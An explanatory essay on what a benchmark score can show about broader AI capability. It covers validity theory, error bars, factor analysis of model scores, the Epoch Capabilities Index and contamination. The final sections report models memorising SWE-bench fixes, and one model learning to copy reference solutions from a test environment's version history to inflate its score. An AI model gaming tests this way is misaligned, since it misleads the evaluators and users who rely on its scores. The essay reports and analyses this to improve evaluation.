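# What One Measured Capability Can Show About a Broader Domain

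## What a test measures and what a broader claim adds

An ability test scores a person or machine on a limited sample of tasks. Readers usually take the score as information about something broader than those tasks. A college reads a placement score as a sign that a student is ready for calculus, and a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) reads a score on science questions as a sign that its model can reason. Psychologists and education researchers have studied when that inference is sound for more than a century, about as long as intelligence tests have existed. People who evaluate AI systems have recently adopted much of their vocabulary.

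GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. It consists of expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Suppose a language model answers 80% of them correctly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) sets out three claims that people draw from GPQA accuracy. The narrowest is that the model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. A wider claim is that it can answer graduate-level questions in specialised scientific fields generally, whatever the format. The widest is that it has general reasoning abilities that extend beyond any human specialism. The same score leaves more of each wider claim to be supported by other evidence, and Salaudeen and colleagues hold that the standard of evidence should rise as the claim widens.

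Developers make the broadest kind of claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, cites Anthropic's description of its model Claude as having "graduate-level reasoning capabilities". Guidance on testing does not always address whether results support such claims. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluators, left the interpretation of results outside the scope of its best-practice document.

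A test's measured dimension is the single quantity it reports, here the percentage of GPQA questions answered correctly. A criterion is something an evaluator could observe directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in one linear algebra textbook. A construct is an ability that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning. The domain is the whole range of tasks and conditions a broad claim covers. For the claim "can do scientific work", the domain would include planning an experiment and noticing that an instrument is faulty.

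*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the profession's guidelines, is published jointly by three American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME). It defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Under this definition, which some theorists reject, a test is neither valid nor invalid in itself. GPQA can therefore be good evidence for the claim about multiple-choice science questions and poor evidence for the claim about general reasoning.

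### The steps from a score to the world

Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* proposes that anyone who makes a claim from test scores should write it out as an argument that states every inference and assumption. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to his framework, lists four inferences: scoring the answers, generalising to performance in the test setting, extrapolating to performance in the real world, and drawing implications for a decision. ETS, the American testing organisation, adds a stage called explanation between generalisation and extrapolation, which attributes the performance to an underlying ability, or construct. For broad claims, the combined chain runs from the observed answers to expected performance on similar items, then to a construct, a domain, and finally behaviour outside the test.

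*New Report*, a February 2026 summary of a longer publication by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. A single percentage tends to blur the two. They differ partly because of sampling error, which is easy to compute. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. Each answer counts as 1 or 0, so the standard deviation of the results is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. Dividing this by the square root of the number of questions gives a standard error of 0.4 ÷ 10 = 0.04. A 95% confidence interval for generalised accuracy is then 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.04, or roughly 72% to 88%.

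The calculation assumes that the 100 questions resemble a random draw from the larger population, but often they do not. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because contestants cannot use calculators, the problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would therefore not predict how it does on similar problems with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

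Contamination is the other common failure. If the test questions, or similar ones, were in a model's training data, the model may have memorised the answers rather than worked them out. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, and they think contamination is the likely reason. NIST has since started a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

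Construct validity is how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the intended construct. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give LinkedIn's puzzle games as an example of poor construct validity. LinkedIn times players at sudoku and then tells them they are smarter than 95% of CEOs. The timing may be accurate, but sudoku speed is a bad measure of how smart someone is.

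Messick's 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, which much later work builds on, named two threats to construct validity that he thought were present in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means that a test misses important parts of the construct. For example, an anxiety test might record heart rate and sweating but not anxious thoughts. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct. It can lower scores, as when a history test is so wordy that poor readers fail questions whose answers they know. It can also raise them, as when a reading test uses a passage that some pupils have already studied.

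Whether a skill counts as irrelevant depends on how the tester defines the construct. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is a proper part of what American mathematics teachers called "mathematical power". When a construct is vague, as reasoning is, it is therefore hard even to identify which skills are irrelevant.

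Testers look for three kinds of evidence at this step. Content validity is how fully the items cover the relevant material. A final exam on a year of chemistry has little of it if all the questions come from the first term. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct, so scores on a multiple-choice reading test should track scores on a test where pupils write about what they have read. Discriminant validity is weak correlation with measures of other constructs. If scores on a supposed reasoning test rise and fall with scores on a test of memorised facts, the reasoning test may be measuring memory.

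Even if a test measures its construct, the broader domain may require abilities that the construct leaves out. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Accuracy on its problems is evidence of mathematical problem-solving, but weak evidence of the common sense, adaptability and monitoring of one's own thinking that human reasoning also involves. The gap is wider when a claim extends from one construct to another, such as from scientific reasoning as GPQA tests it to the medical reasoning behind a correct diagnosis. Anyone making that claim has to show how the two are related. Psychologists call an explicit map of how constructs relate to each other and to observable measures a nomological network, and Salaudeen and colleagues report that AI evaluation doesn't have one.

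A total score lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another, as Messick pointed out in discussing a placement test for algebra and calculus. A student who is excellent at factoring but poor at fractions can get the same total as one who is decent at both. If the domain requires every skill, the total doesn't show that the first student lacks one.

**From the domain to behaviour outside the test.** Messick observed that people typically extrapolate from test scores by presuming that the scores are related to behaviour outside the test. This presumption is the weak point, because tasks outside a test do not come with four answer options and may have no right answer. The most direct evidence for such a relationship is criterion validity, the degree to which scores predict or agree with an outcome that people care about for its own sake. If models with higher GPQA accuracy also score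 higher on doctoral qualifying examinations, GPQA has criterion validity for those examinations.

A well-established link of this kind can support a prediction without identifying the construct. Salaudeen and colleagues allow that Olympiad accuracy might reliably predict accuracy on college linear algebra even if nobody can say what ability the two share. In Messick's example of poor readers, a heavy reading load spoils a test as a measure of subject knowledge, but it does no harm to a prediction of job performance if the job itself involves a lot of reading. However, the prediction covers only the outcome that someone has checked.

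Decisions then depend on the whole chain and on a judgement about where to set the cut-off. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and developers of models in the higher-risk class have considerably more obligations.

### How much the error bar covers

The interval of 72% to 88% applies only to questions of the same kind as those in the test. Adding more of these questions would narrow it. With 800 correct out of 1,000, the same formula gives about 77.5% to 82.5%, but this narrower interval still gives no information about other kinds of questions.

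Suppose that half of the domain named in a claim consists of questions like the tested ones and the other half consists of untested tasks. Accuracy over the whole domain is then the average of 80% and an unknown figure between 0% and 100%, so it could be anything from 40% to 90%. Including the sampling error widens the range only a little, to between 36% and 94%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the untested half and would remain even if the benchmark had a million questions of the same kind.

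Few people would treat every value in that range as equally likely. A model that does well on physics questions is surely more likely to do well on engineering questions than one that fails at physics. But narrowing the range requires a belief about how performance on the two kinds of task is related, and 100 answers of a single kind are no evidence for or against that belief.

### Four kinds of broad claim

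Broad claims also differ in form, and the form changes the evidence they need.

A claim about level states that a system can do X, but "can" may mean that the system sometimes does X or that it usually does. Bean and colleagues describe an experiment with repeated trials in which the highest scores came from answers that the models produced only with low probability, so the models were able to solve the tasks but unlikely to do so. An official worried about misuse may care about what is possible, and a hospital about what usually happens. An average score does not distinguish between the two. NIST found that a group of models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, however, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same problem, and their scores varied more from problem to problem.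 A claim about level therefore needs a stated success rate and stated conditions, as well as test items that cover X.

A flawed test can still rank models correctly even if it misstates how capable each one is. If a badly worded question lowers two models' scores by the same amount, their order doesn't change. But a flaw that affects one model more than the other can change the order, and Bean and colleagues warn that complicated instructions can disproportionately lower weaker models' scores. A ranking also has to hold beyond the questions asked. In NIST's analysis of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so their order on the benchmark was not a reliable guide to their order on similar questions.

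To show a trend, a measure must keep its meaning over time. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high still shows warming. Benchmarks are less steady, because their questions leak into training data and developers come to favour techniques that suit a popular benchmark. However, Stanford HAI notes that new training methods that did better on benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, also tended to produce better models for other tasks. That finding was about methods, and people now often make a different claim, that benchmark gains indicate how useful a particular model will be in practice.

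A claim of absence, that a system cannot do X, depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and effort that evaluators use to bring out the system's best performance, and one success under better conditions is enough to refute it. If a system fails all 100 items on a test, its true success rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, but only on similar items and with the same elicitation. Messick's two threats are especially serious for claims of absence, since a low score may mean that the test left out something that would have let the competence show, or contained something irrelevant that got in its way. For example, a model that is bad at producing JSON, a data format that many benchmarks require, can appear incapable of many tasks that it could otherwise do.

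### Three views of the step

Researchers disagree about how well a single score can support claims of these kinds. Some think performance on very different tasks varies together along a general dimension, so a good measure of that dimension is evidence about untested domains. Others think a score is evidence only about the tasks in the test and very similar ones. A third group thinks no general rule applies, and that each broad claim needs its own argument, with evidence for every step between the score and the claim.

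## The case that one general dimension carries across domains

To learn how performance on one kind of question relates to performance on another, researchers need scores from many test-takers who have each taken several different tests. A hundred answers to one kind of question cannot show this. If the people who do best on one test nearly always do best on the others, a new person's score on one is evidence about their scores on the others. The first of the three views rests on this pattern, which psychologists discovered long before anyone tested a language model.

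In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the rest, and he proposed that a single general intelligence, later known as g, was responsible. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold, in which scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that one set predicts the other perfectly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) summarises later research. People with better verbal skills also tend to have better spatial skills, better memories and faster processing, and the average correlation across a wide range of cognitive tests is about 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor, the single statistical dimension behind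 most of this shared variation, accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in people's test performance. Researchers have found something like it in many human cultures and in orangutans, dogs and deer.

People who think one general dimension carries across domains argue that abilities share a large component, and that it has turned up in so many different tests that it would be surprising if the next test were unrelated to the others. A good measure of this component is then evidence about domains that nobody has tested yet. The argument doesn't require all abilities to be the same, and half or more of the variance in human scores is unrelated to the general factor. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) explain that if a model's strength in one use didn't help predict its strength in another, anyone who wanted to use it for something new would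 have to evaluate it again from scratch.

### How factor analysis works

Suppose 1,000 people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation. An analyst rescales the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each test then contributes one unit of variance, for a total of three. The analyst next calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. Suppose all three correlations are 0.5.

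Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights alone would increase the variance. In this example the best weights are equal, and the resulting sum, called the first component, has a variance of 2. It therefore captures 2 of the 3 units of variance, or 67%. If the tests had been uncorrelated, it would have captured only 33%. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components.

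Factor analysis assumes that each test score is the sum of two parts, one due to a common factor that nobody can observe directly and one specific to that test, which includes measurement error. A test's loading is its correlation with the common factor. If the factor is the only reason two tests are related, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings. So if three tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, each has a loading of about 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance due to the factor, which is 50% in this example.

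In the same data, the general dimension accounts for 67% of the variance by principal component analysis and 50% by factor analysis, because a principal component also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not comparable. They also add less information beyond the correlations than they may seem to. When all the tests correlate equally, the general factor's share of the variance equals the correlation between them, which is why human correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 go with a general factor of 40 to 50%.

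To decide how many dimensions are real, analysts often use parallel analysis, in which they run the same procedure on random numbers and keep only the dimensions that are larger than chance would produce. In exploratory factor analysis, the data determine which tests load on which factors, whereas in confirmatory factor analysis the researcher specifies the structure in advance and checks how closely it reproduces the observed correlations.

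All of these methods describe differences between test-takers. If everyone's arithmetic score fell by 20 points, no correlation would change. A strong general factor can therefore exist even when every test-taker is bad at some of the tasks.

### The general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac applied the method to language models, with each model taking the place of a person. Their paper first appeared in 2023, but the version in the journal *Intelligence* uses results they downloaded in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the 3,862 models were near-copies, which might have inflated the correlations, so Ilić and Gignac cut the sample to 591. The 12 tests covered reading comprehension, mathematics, commonsense reasoning and knowledge of subjects such as law and health.

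Every correlation was positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. The average was 0.73, much higher than in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected a general factor with four narrower factors beneath it, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with a single factor didn't fit well enough either. The model that did fit had a general factor behind all 12 tests, a weaker factor for reading and subject knowledge, and allowances for three pairs of tests that were especially closely related. In this model the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac chose this model after seeing the data, so the 66% is weaker evidence than it would have been if their original prediction had succeeded, but the positive correlations don't depend on that choice.

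Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, and none of the 12 measured spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed. Ilić and Gignac accept that the tests' similarity may have inflated the general factor, but they point out that the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a standard human intelligence test, are also alike and correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. The models' tests correlated more strongly partly because models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes the measurements more precise. Across the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The lowest correlation was between two short tests made from the same pool of elementary mathematics questions, so a shared subject did not guarantee a close relationship.

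Ilić and Gignac also caution that they may have found general "achievement", meaning expertise acquired through training, rather than general intelligence. An intelligence test is supposed to use problems that are new to the person taking it, but a language model may have trained on a great deal of material that resembles the test. They called the factor "artificial general ability" to avoid deciding between the two. If it reflects achievement, there is less reason to expect it to carry over to tasks that training did not cover.

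Other analyses have found similarly strong factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. The paper presents this as support for a general capability but also as a defect of current testing, because it suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

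Holm and colleagues tested 83 models on eight tasks in Danish, ranging from citizenship test questions to summarising local news. The first principal component captured 75% of the variance. They also report about 95% from a factor analysis. This can't be a share of the total variance, because no single factor can account for more of the total than the first principal component does, so it is presumably a share of the variance that the tests have in common. More usefully, they compared their ranking with the preferences of Danish speakers who chose between answers without knowing which model had written them, and found a correlation of about 0.8 across 18 models. The correlation with two English leaderboards was only about 0.5, but just 12 and 15 models overlapped.

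An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues found three factors rather than one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It used 29 models and had an average correlation of 0.56, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The *ADELE technical blog* treats the conflict between this result and single-factor findings as a sign that the choice of tests is not yet good enough for the method. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, and nobody has done the equivalent for AI. Even if a general dimension exists, a leaderboard average may be a rough measure of it. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models and found substantial measurement noise in aggregate leaderboard scores.

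### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ordinary factor analysis works best when every model has a score on every test. AI results are rarely that complete, because developers stop reporting a benchmark once their models score close to 100% on it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to handle the missing scores. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the original method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or about a fifth.

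The index borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare pupils who had sat different exams. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark with one equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly the expected score changes with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. A steep benchmark is therefore good at separating models only when their capabilities are close to its difficulty.

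Overlapping results put models and benchmarks on a single scale. For example, if three benchmarks all have a slope of 0.1 and model A scores 73% on the first, its capability is 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty. It scores 50% on the second, so the second must be 10 points harder than the first. Model B has never taken the first benchmark but scores 73% on the second. It is therefore 10 points more capable than model A, and the equation predicts that it would score 88% on the first. If B has also taken the third benchmark, that benchmark can be placed on the scale too. The real calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end carry little information.

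The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 140 means only that a model is halfway between those two. The index does not use a model's release date or the amount of computing power that went into it.

This method assumes a general dimension. It would give each model a single capability number even if the model's abilities were unrelated, and Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe a model. The evidence for the general dimension is how well these numbers predict benchmark scores. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. However, the capability numbers were calculated from those same scores, so a better test is to predict something that was not used in the calculation.

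Ho and colleagues ran such a test with the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. They fitted a line between capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85. It was 0.75 when they used only GPQA Diamond, a subset of the science questions in GPQA, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. The R² for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, was 0.97, but this was based on only about 10 models, and high values are easy to get with so few. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average. METR's tasks are software tasks and SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark,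 so here the general score predicted time horizons better than a test from the same field did.

Scores may rise together because developers prepare for the benchmarks they expect to report. Ho and colleagues tested this by estimating capability twice, once from recent benchmarks that major developers had publicly reported and once from recent benchmarks that they had not. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher (on the paper's original scale, where the best models gained about 0.55 units a year), and the difference was not statistically significant. This is evidence against heavy gaming of particular benchmarks, but it doesn't establish whether the general dimension is what Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep", with one ability behind all the scores, or "contingent", with developers working on many separate abilities at once.

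### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* also reports correlations between individual benchmarks. These are rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two benchmarks and ignore the size of the gaps between them. The median across all pairs was 0.73, though the page gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different ones, a difference that Epoch AI calls modest. If abilities in mathematics and coding were largely separate, the difference should be much larger.

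ECI itself had a median correlation of 0.90 with these benchmarks. That figure is less impressive than it looks because Epoch calculates the index from those benchmarks.

Some pairs have as few as five models in common. With five models, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. A median can also hide weak relationships. ECI's median correlation was 0.90, but its correlations with individual benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96.

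Epoch's more serious warning is that the range of model release dates affects how closely benchmarks agree. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any benchmark will rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can differ much more from those of other benchmarks.

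A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two tests correlate at only 0.3 among models released in the same year. An equal number of newer models show the same weak correlation among themselves but score two standard deviations higher on both tests. The correlation across the combined group is 0.65. A correlation close to Epoch's 0.68 can therefore come from tests that correlate weakly among models of the same generation, which are the models buyers and regulators usually want to compare.

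### What a correlation of 0.68 is worth

If we generously assume that the rank correlation of 0.68 holds for the models in question, two benchmarks from different categories share about 46% of their variance (0.68 squared). This calculation treats 0.68 as an ordinary correlation between normally distributed scores, which makes little difference because a rank correlation of 0.68 between such scores corresponds to an ordinary one of about 0.70.

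A model that scores two standard deviations above average on a mathematics benchmark is in roughly the top 2% of models. Given the correlation of 0.68 between the two benchmarks, its expected score on a coding benchmark is 0.68 × 2 = 1.36 standard deviations above average, or about the top 9%. Actual scores scatter around that prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.46), or about 0.73. The 95% range is therefore 1.36 ± 1.96 × 0.73, or about −0.1 to 2.8, which spans from slightly worse than average at coding to better than 99% of models.

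The mathematics score raises the chance that the model is above average at coding from 50% to about 97%. Without that score, the 95% range for coding would have been about −2 to 2. But the chance that the model is as exceptional at coding as it is at mathematics, with a score at least two standard deviations above average, is only about 19%. Staying within one category helps only to a limited extent. With a correlation of 0.79, the expected score rises to 1.58, but the 95% range is still about 0.4 to 2.8.

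Comparisons between models are more predictable. If two models are picked at random, the one with the higher mathematics score will also have the higher coding score about 74% of the time. This rises to about 90% if their mathematics scores differ by two standard deviations. Group averages are even more predictable. For 20 models that all score two standard deviations above average in mathematics, the 95% range for their average coding score is about 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations above average, provided that the models depart from the prediction independently. Models from the same developer may well depart in the same direction, which would widen the range.

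A better measure of the general dimension narrows the predicted range for a single model, up to a point. If every pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.68, the average of ten of them would correlate with a new one at about 0.81, because the parts specific to each benchmark would partly cancel out. This is one reason to prefer an index like ECI to a single benchmark. Even a perfect measure of the general dimension would correlate with the new benchmark at only √0.68, or about 0.82. A model two standard deviations above average on it would still have a 95% range of about 0.5 to 2.8 standard deviations above average on the new benchmark. The remaining uncertainty comes from whatever is specific to the new benchmark, so more testing of the general dimension would not reduce it.

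These figures all describe a model's position relative to other models. Many broad claims are about how well a model performs in absolute terms. To predict that, the ECI equation also requires the new task's difficulty and slope, which nobody knows until some models have tried it. Suppose two models have ECI scores of 140 and 150, and a new benchmark has a slope of 0.1. If its difficulty is 145, they should score about 38% and 62%. If its difficulty is 180, they should score about 2% and 5%. The second model scores higher either way, but on the harder benchmark neither model can do the work. The general dimension is therefore much better evidence for a ranking that holds on average than for a claim about what one model can do in one domain.

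Individual models depart from the predictions, sometimes in consistent ways. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than their capability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can have a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field. Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to produce the cyber index.

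## The case that a score speaks only for the tasks tested

Nearly all the evidence for a general dimension compares one benchmark with another, so it is weak evidence about work that nobody has turned into a benchmark. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that adding more benchmarks would not fix this. They compare benchmarks meant to measure general ability to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street book. The museum is supposed to contain "everything in the whole wide world", but its rooms hold only some things, and the door labelled "Everything Else" leads outside.

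In their view, a benchmark for "language understanding" or "visual understanding" resembles this museum. Particular people chose a finite number of items for it at a particular time, and no such collection, however large, can represent an ability that applies everywhere.

Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for concrete tasks but study broader abilities by other means, such as analysing a system's errors or removing its components one at a time to see what each contributes. When researchers in speech recognition and machine translation began to compete on shared datasets in the 1980s, they could check each dataset against a practical job, such as transcribing speech. Nobody can check a dataset against "understanding" this way, because understanding isn't a single job.

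### The choice of tasks

Whoever chooses the tasks for a general benchmark also decides what counts as the ability. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) was for several years the standard test of whether a model understood English. Its creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped many for practical reasons, such as licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for models to improve. The final set had two tasks about single sentences, two about similarity and paraphrase, and four about whether one sentence follows from another. It did not systematically cover negation or how context changes what a speaker means. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience". Even so, when a Microsoft model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, the company called the result "an important milestone toward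 general AI".

One of ImageNet's creators described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, but its categories came from WordNet, an English-language database that linguists had built for other purposes. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Searching in Hindi would have returned very different pictures of weddings and spices. A model could therefore do well on ImageNet and still fail to recognise a wedding in India.

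These examples are old, and two benchmarks can't show how common the problem is. A review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues gives a better idea. It started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded what its creators wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what evidence they gave for their claims.

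About 22% of the articles didn't define what they were measuring. Among those that did, 48% used a definition that other researchers contest, such as one for "harmlessness". Only about 41% of the benchmarks (0.782 × 0.522) therefore had a widely accepted definition. In 12% of cases the creators took all their test items from datasets that happened to be available, and in another 27% they took some of them that way. Only 17% used any random sampling, which the error bars discussed earlier depend on. Most (84%) compared models without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

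The exact percentages are uncertain. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the articles, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Bean and colleagues draw a milder conclusion than Raji and colleagues, since they think better definitions and sampling would fix much of the problem. They judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, and want more clarity only where people treat the result as evidence of logical reasoning. Their figures show that many benchmark creators haven't justified a broad claim, but don't show that it would be impossible to justify one.

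### A vocabulary test used for language

The same problem occurs in tests of people. Researchers who study large numbers of children often use a vocabulary test as a cheap stand-in for language ability. *How we measure language skills of children at scale* (2023) examines this practice with data on 1,626 ten-year-olds from the Raine Study, a long-running Australian study of child development. Of these, 104 had developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty with learning and using language.

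On a test of how many words they understood, the 104 children averaged only 0.38 standard deviations below the mean. If their scores were normally distributed and as spread out as other children's, a clinician who flagged anyone at least 1.5 standard deviations below the mean would catch about 14 of them (13%) and miss the other 90. Four tests from a broader language assessment did predict the disorder. They included tests of repeating sentences and putting sentences together, which depend much more on grammar.

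Vocabulary might still correlate well with overall language ability across the whole sample. The children with the disorder made up only 6% of it, so a vocabulary test could miss most of them without lowering the correlation much. A high correlation between two tests therefore does not make one a safe substitute for the other, especially if the purpose is to find an unusual group.

The study also counts against the strictest version of the view, because repeating sentences is a narrow task too, but it was informative about a disorder that affects language much more widely.

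### Skill and intelligence

Generalizing from a score calls for more caution with machines than with children. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that nobody is born knowing how to play chess. A person who plays well must have learned, and could have used the same general abilities to learn something else. A chess program may have no such abilities. Its programmers may have built the skill in directly, in which case its moves reflect their intelligence.

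Chollet separates skill (how well a system performs a task) from intelligence (how efficiently it acquires new skills). To compare the intelligence of two systems, an evaluator has to consider what each already knew, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks were from that experience, and a test score contains none of this information.

Developers can "buy" skill, as he puts it, by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. His example is a simple lookup table for a video game, which stores many situations and a good action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and takes the action listed there. With unlimited data, the table could reach any level of skill at the game, but its ability to generalise would not improve. If someone changed the rules, its stored actions might be useless.

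Differences in practice weaken the analogy between factor analyses of people and of models. People have broadly similar innate knowledge and limited time to practise, so a high score is evidence of how well they learn. A developer can train a model on millions of examples of whatever a test contains.

Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were conceptually close to his lookup table, though he allowed that later systems might do better. His judgement doesn't settle how far current models generalise. His lasting claim is that high scores on familiar tasks could not show that a system generalises. He agrees that a skill score is the right measure if the task itself is all that anyone wants from the system.

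His alternative was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later known as ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that should require little beyond the basic knowledge of objects, numbers and space that people are born with. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the narrow view to this test too, warning that it may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence.

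### Contamination

The most direct way for a developer to raise a score without improving the broader ability is to train on the test, and this can happen by accident. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. The projects are public, so the original fixes are too, and developers train their models on many of the same projects.

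OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies, for 15 turns on each problem, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced one problem's description and fix, including the line numbers, from the problem's identifier alone.

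In another case, the hidden tests required a specific parameter name that the problem description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 passed anyway, and its written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

The audit shows that the models had been trained on some of the problems, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had been trained on, and concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. Contamination may also help explain why SWE-bench Verified predicted METR's time horizons so poorly.

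### Training aimed at the test

A model can also learn to pass a test without memorising its answers. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for outputs that score well, often on an automatic check. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) observe that any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark can also be optimised for. Some evaluation platforms are now also training platforms.

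*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, reports that a training run for its model Laguna M.1 improved by 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The new score of about 64% would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models, but there was no matching jump on other benchmarks. The test environment contained each project's version history, and the model had learned to look up the reference solution there. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions in the same way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

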